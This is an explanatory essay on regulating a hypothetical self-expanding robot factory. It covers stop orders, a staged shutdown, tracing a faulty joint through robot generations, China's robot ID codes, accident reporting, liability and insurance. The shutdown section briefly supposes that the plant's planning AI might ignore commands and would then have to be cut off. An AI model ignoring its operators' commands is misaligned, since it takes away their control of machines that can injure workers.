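An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant. Under the law reproduced in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, the inspector warns the workers and the employer, and recommends that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal district court for an order. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that OSHA may also post a notice of the danger, but the notice does not require anyone to stop work. A judge can issue an order without first hearing from the employer, but that order lasts no more than five days. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, a worker at risk can sue to make the Secretary seek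 an order.

The American law refers to dangers in "any place of employment" and does not specify who must be at risk. A government lawyer could argue that the law covers neighbours, but the rest of the Act protects workers, so a judge might disagree. The argument would be even weaker for a hall that no employee enters. California's inspectors can ban the use of a machine themselves, but only if it is an imminent hazard to employees. To protect the public, officials would probably turn to the local fire marshal or, for dangerous fumes, to the Environmental Protection Agency's emergency powers under the Clean Air Act.

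In Britain, Section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lets an inspector issue a prohibition notice, which forbids an activity until someone has removed the danger. The inspector can issue the notice before the activity begins, so it could keep a new hall from opening. According to *Types of notice*, the Health and Safety Executive's guidance for inspectors, the employer need not have broken any law. An inspector can also issue a notice for dangers to the public, because the Act protects people outside the workforce and Section 22 is not limited to risks to workers.

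An employer has 21 days to appeal to a tribunal, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it, according to the HSE's *Notice of appeal*. At the hearing, the HSE must show that the risk more likely than not existed, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Bedford Row. The tribunal can consider evidence gathered after the notice was issued. In 2018 the Supreme Court allowed the oil company Chevron to rely on later laboratory tests, which showed that corroded metalwork on an offshore platform had been strong enough. An inspector can therefore stop a robot with a suspect joint immediately and have the joint tested in a laboratory later, which is the right order if the joint might kill someone.

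The process in Chapter VI of the EU's Machinery Regulation is slower. An authority with good reason to think a machine is dangerous must evaluate it and, if the machine breaks the rules, give the manufacturer a reasonable time to fix it. If the manufacturer doesn't, the authority must have the machine withdrawn or recalled, or restrict or ban its supply. The authority must also require action on a machine that meets every safety requirement but is still dangerous.

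These remedies suit robots on sale better than robots their maker keeps. Withdrawal stops a product from reaching the market, and recall gets it back from users who have already been supplied with it. The robots that the example plant adds to its own fleet have never been on the market. An authority could order the plant to correct them, but if the plant refused, the bans listed in the Regulation would forbid supplying the robots, not using them. The outgoing 2006 directive is clearer because it lets governments prohibit putting a dangerous machine into service. The new Regulation also mentions "appropriate restrictive measures", which may cover use, but an operator could challenge that reading in court. National labour inspectors can usually act faster, although their powers mainly protect workers.

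None of these powers covers rapid growth in itself, so a licence should include a separate power to freeze growth. This power should require a lower standard of proof than an order to close, because a freeze leaves the existing robots at work, and a mistaken freeze therefore harms the operator much less than a mistaken closure. A freeze might be justified if the operator could not explain its stock records within two weeks.

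### Shutting down the example plant

An orderly shutdown starts with the steps that endanger nobody and leaves the software running until the robots no longer need it.

| Step | What staff do | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt new building | Stop releasing materials and activation codes for new robots, machines and halls | It is safe to do at once, and the plant is adding about two robots a day |
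| 2. Halt dispatch | Hold lorries, robots bound for other sites, and outgoing designs and software | Faulty robots are easier to find while they are still on the site |
| 3. Stop motion | Have robots put down their loads, walk to a parking area and sit; let fixed machines finish their cycle | Robots need power and working software to park |
| 4. Make energy and processes safe | Lower raised parts, release compressed air, stop charging, cool or empty furnaces, clear paint fumes | Staff can approach the machines once the robots have parked |
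| 5. Secure the software | Copy the logs, cut off the planning AI, change passwords and delete waiting orders | Nothing in the plant still depends on the planner |

If a robot is about to hurt someone, staff should press the nearest emergency stop first. If they suspect that an intruder controls the planning software, or that the software is ignoring commands, they should cut it off immediately and use the separate safety system to stop the robots.

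Cutting the mains immediately would not stop robots that carry their own batteries, and it could leave 1,000 robots moving around a dark hall with no ventilation. Solvent vapour would build up in the paint shop, and a furnace might lose its cooling water while it still held molten metal. Magnetic and suction grippers without a backup would drop whatever they were holding. If staff could also cut the batteries remotely, humanoids that need power to balance might fall.

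The EU's Machinery Regulation accounts for this problem in Annex III. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and a power failure must not make a machine drop its load. A machine may also have an operational stop, which keeps the motors powered while the control system checks that nothing moves. A humanoid robot could use this stop to stand still until staff support it.

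A stop order should leave time to shut equipment down safely. An American court can let people stay in a dangerous area if they are needed for a safe and orderly shutdown. A British inspector could serve one notice stopping the robots immediately and another giving staff six hours to empty the furnaces.

The operator should practise the whole sequence, because the time it takes can grow with the plant. Suppose 2% of the robots fail to park, and 12 technicians work in pairs that each need 15 minutes to secure a robot. They would finish in about an hour at a plant with 1,000 robots, but would need nearly seven hours at one with 8,000, which is longer than a robot's battery lasts.

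### A faulty joint two generations later

Suppose the example plant has been running for two years and has 4,000 robots, not counting those it has scrapped or sold. A technician finds a loose shoulder joint and traces it to a bad batch fitted to 40 of the original 1,000 robots. A loose joint could cause an arm to fall. It also makes these robots tighten bolts badly, so the robots they build may have loose shoulders too and pass the fault on.

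Each robot goes through 20 assembly stations, with a randomly chosen robot working at each, and new robots join the line at the start of the following year. Only the station that tightens the shoulder bolts can pass on the fault. In the first year, 4% of the robots at that station are faulty, and they assemble the shoulders of 40 new robots. In the second year, the 40 original faulty robots and the 40 suspect robots from the first year each assemble the shoulders of one more robot, which adds another 80. The plant therefore has to examine 160 robots, provided it can identify which robot tightened each shoulder.

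If the plant recorded only which 20 robots worked on each new one, and not which job each of them did, any new robot that a suspect robot worked on would also become suspect. The chance that a first-year robot avoided all the faulty ones is 0.96^20, or 44%, so about 560 of the 1,000 would be suspect. By the second year, 30% of the robots on the line would be suspect, and so would almost all of the 2,000 new robots they helped build.

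| Records the plant has | Robots to examine | Work for one engineer, at 200 robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Which joint each robot has, and which robot did each job | 160 | Under 10 months |
| Which joint each robot has, and which robots worked on it, but not the job each did | About 2,600 | 13 years |
| No record of which robots have the bad joints | 4,000 | 20 years |

The same job records would identify the presses, storage racks and safety fences that the faulty robots built. Test rigs need checking first, because a badly built rig could have passed hundreds of loose shoulders. The plant also needs repair records, because technicians may have moved a faulty joint to another robot, and it needs sales records to trace suspect robots that have left the plant. If it sold 870 robots over the two years, about a fifth of its output, around 35 of them would be suspect. European authorities could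 order a recall of those 35 even if they could not recall the robots still in the plant.

The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to carry its model name, year of construction and serial or batch number, if it has one. These markings may narrow the search only to every robot of one model built in one year, which is 2,000 robots in this example. A licence should therefore require job records, and the plant should keep them as long as any robot or machine they describe is in use.

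Staff should first check the measuring tools against an outside reference, then repair the robots that tighten shoulders, and only then let those robots repair others. Until all the repairs are finished, nobody should work within reach of a suspect arm.

### China's identity numbers

China has already begun to give each humanoid robot its own ID code. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a 29-digit code made up of country, company and model codes and a 17-digit serial number. More than 100 companies had registered over 28,000 robots by early June. Manufacturers must recall robots with common defects, and nobody may refurbish and resell scrapped ones. According to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*, the system also logs joint wear, battery condition and AI training history. These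 logs might reveal a bad batch of joints before one failed.

In November 2026 the industry ministry published draft rules that would extend identity codes to every kind of robot, including industrial arms, according to the technology site ITHome. Comments were due by 5 December. The recommended national standard for the code's format was also still a draft.

On 2 December the ministry proposed a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoids. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that each robot would need a unique, tamper-proof identifier. Most of the proposal concerns privacy and emotional dependence on robots, which matter little in a factory. The Hong Kong outlet Unwire points out that the ministry is only asking whether to begin work on the standard. Comments close on 9 December. The ministry is also consulting on eight other mandatory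 standards, which ITHome says include the electrical and mechanical safety of humanoids. According to the Russian news site 72news, the plan allows 18 months to write each standard, so the identifier requirement is unlikely to take effect before mid-2028.

A tamper-proof number on each robot would make it harder to hide a faulty one or pass it off as another. The number alone would not identify the robot's builder or a joint that a technician had replaced, so a self-expanding factory would need to link it to records of the robot's parts and jobs.

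### Reporting an accident

Most reporting rules depend on an injury, so a regulator may never hear about a robot that narrowly misses someone.

| Place | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The injured worker's employer, to OSHA or the state agency | A death | 8 hours |
| United States | The same | A hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye | 24 hours |
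| Great Britain | The employer or whoever controls the site, to the HSE or local authority | A death, a listed serious injury, certain injuries to the public, or a listed dangerous occurrence | Notice without delay, full report within 10 days |
| Great Britain | The same | An injury that keeps a worker from normal work for more than seven days | 15 days |
| European Union | The machine's manufacturer, to the national authority | A machine that breaks the safety rules and presents a risk | Immediately |

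EU employers must also report workplace accidents under national rules, and deadlines vary by country. Britain's list of dangerous occurrences covers some near misses, such as a crane collapse or a fire that stops work for more than a day, but not a robot that swings and narrowly misses a technician.

In the United States, if a contractor's technician loses a hand at the example plant, the maintenance firm would normally report the injury, and the plant operator might not have to. A licence should give the operator its own duty to report. The operator could have 24 hours to tell the regulator about anything built without approval and any malfunction that a driverless mine in Western Australia would have to report, such as a machine failing to stop. This duty would apply whether or not anyone was hurt. If the fault lay in a shared design, the regulator could then warn every other plant that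 used it.

### What investigators can establish

After an accident, inspectors should first preserve the evidence. Britain's 1974 Act lets them take away a dangerous machine, have it dismantled and tested, copy documents, require witnesses to answer questions, and order people to leave the scene undisturbed. Prosecutors cannot use the answers against the person who gave them, which makes it easier for a technician to admit a mistake. In a robot factory, the order to leave the scene undisturbed should also cover software, because an automatic update could destroy evidence.

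Electronic records do not always show what caused an accident. In 2025 a robotics technician sued Tesla and FANUC for $51 million over an accident at Tesla's car factory in Fremont, California. According to the complaint, he was helping an engineer dismantle a FANUC robot in July 2023 when its arm suddenly released and struck him with the force of a counterbalance of about 8,000 pounds (3,600 kilograms). The complaint is only one side's account, so it does not establish who should have secured the arm or whether the instructions were adequate. A counterbalance can move an arm even when the power is off, so the robot's log might not show the cause. Investigators would need photographs of the arm and its locks, the maintenance instructions and statements from both men.

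In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company, claiming that it had fired him for warning that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims and said it had fired him for poor performance. An engineer could estimate from the gash how hard the robot had struck, and could repeat the force tests on the same model. Investigators would need the robot's software version and commands from that day to explain why it struck the door. No one had been injured, and American law did not require Figure to report damage to a refrigerator, so the public learned of the allegation from the lawsuit.

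### Who pays

Perlo and colleagues argue that highly autonomous robots need new rules on accountability and liability, because it may be unclear whom to blame for a machine's decision. Under existing law, several companies can already be held liable for a factory accident. Proving what went wrong is often harder than identifying who could be liable, especially when one company built the robot, uses it and holds all the records.

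Suppose a robot's arm falls on one of the 12 visiting technicians. In the United States, the maintenance firm's workers' compensation insurance would pay for treatment and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, the technician normally cannot sue the maintenance firm. The technician can still sue the plant operator for negligence and, if another company sold the robot, can sue that company over a defect, usually without proving that it was careless.

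That last claim is difficult if the operator built the robot for itself, because American product liability generally applies to companies that sell or distribute products. It is even harder for the operator's own employees. California lets workers sue their employer over an injury from a defective product it made only if the employer had sold or transferred the product to an independent company, which then provided it for the workers' use. A robot that has never left the plant doesn't meet this condition.

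The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, is better suited to such a plant. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, so the supplier of a faulty AI model may also be liable. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later from an update under its control.

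The old rules still apply to robots already in service on 9 December, so a growing plant could have identical robots under different liability laws. The operator should record the day each robot first works, because the year of construction on the label would not show which law applies to a robot built in 2026. Member states must also pass their own laws to apply the directive. If one is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a company.

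Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for business. If a battery fire spread from the plant, a neighbour could claim for a burned house, but the factory next door would have to use ordinary national law. The directive also does not cover repairs to the defective robots, so the operator would bear the cost of a recall unless a contract or insurance policy passed it to a supplier.

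When a company uses the robots it makes, an important source of warnings is lost, because there is no outside customer to complain, demand a refund or keep its own maintenance records. The plant may repair the same fault 50 times without anyone outside hearing of it. The new directive helps after an injury, because a court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. National rules that protect employers from lawsuits may still limit what the plant's own workers can claim.

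A right to compensation is also worth little if the company that owns the robots has no money. Most British employers must carry at least £5 million of insurance for injuries to their employees, but this minimum does not rise with the number of robots, and the insurance does not cover neighbours. A licence could require insurance for everyone the plant might hurt, with a higher minimum each time the number of robots doubles. The insurer would then have its own reason to ask which robots had built which others, and could refuse to cover the next thousand robots if the operator did not know.
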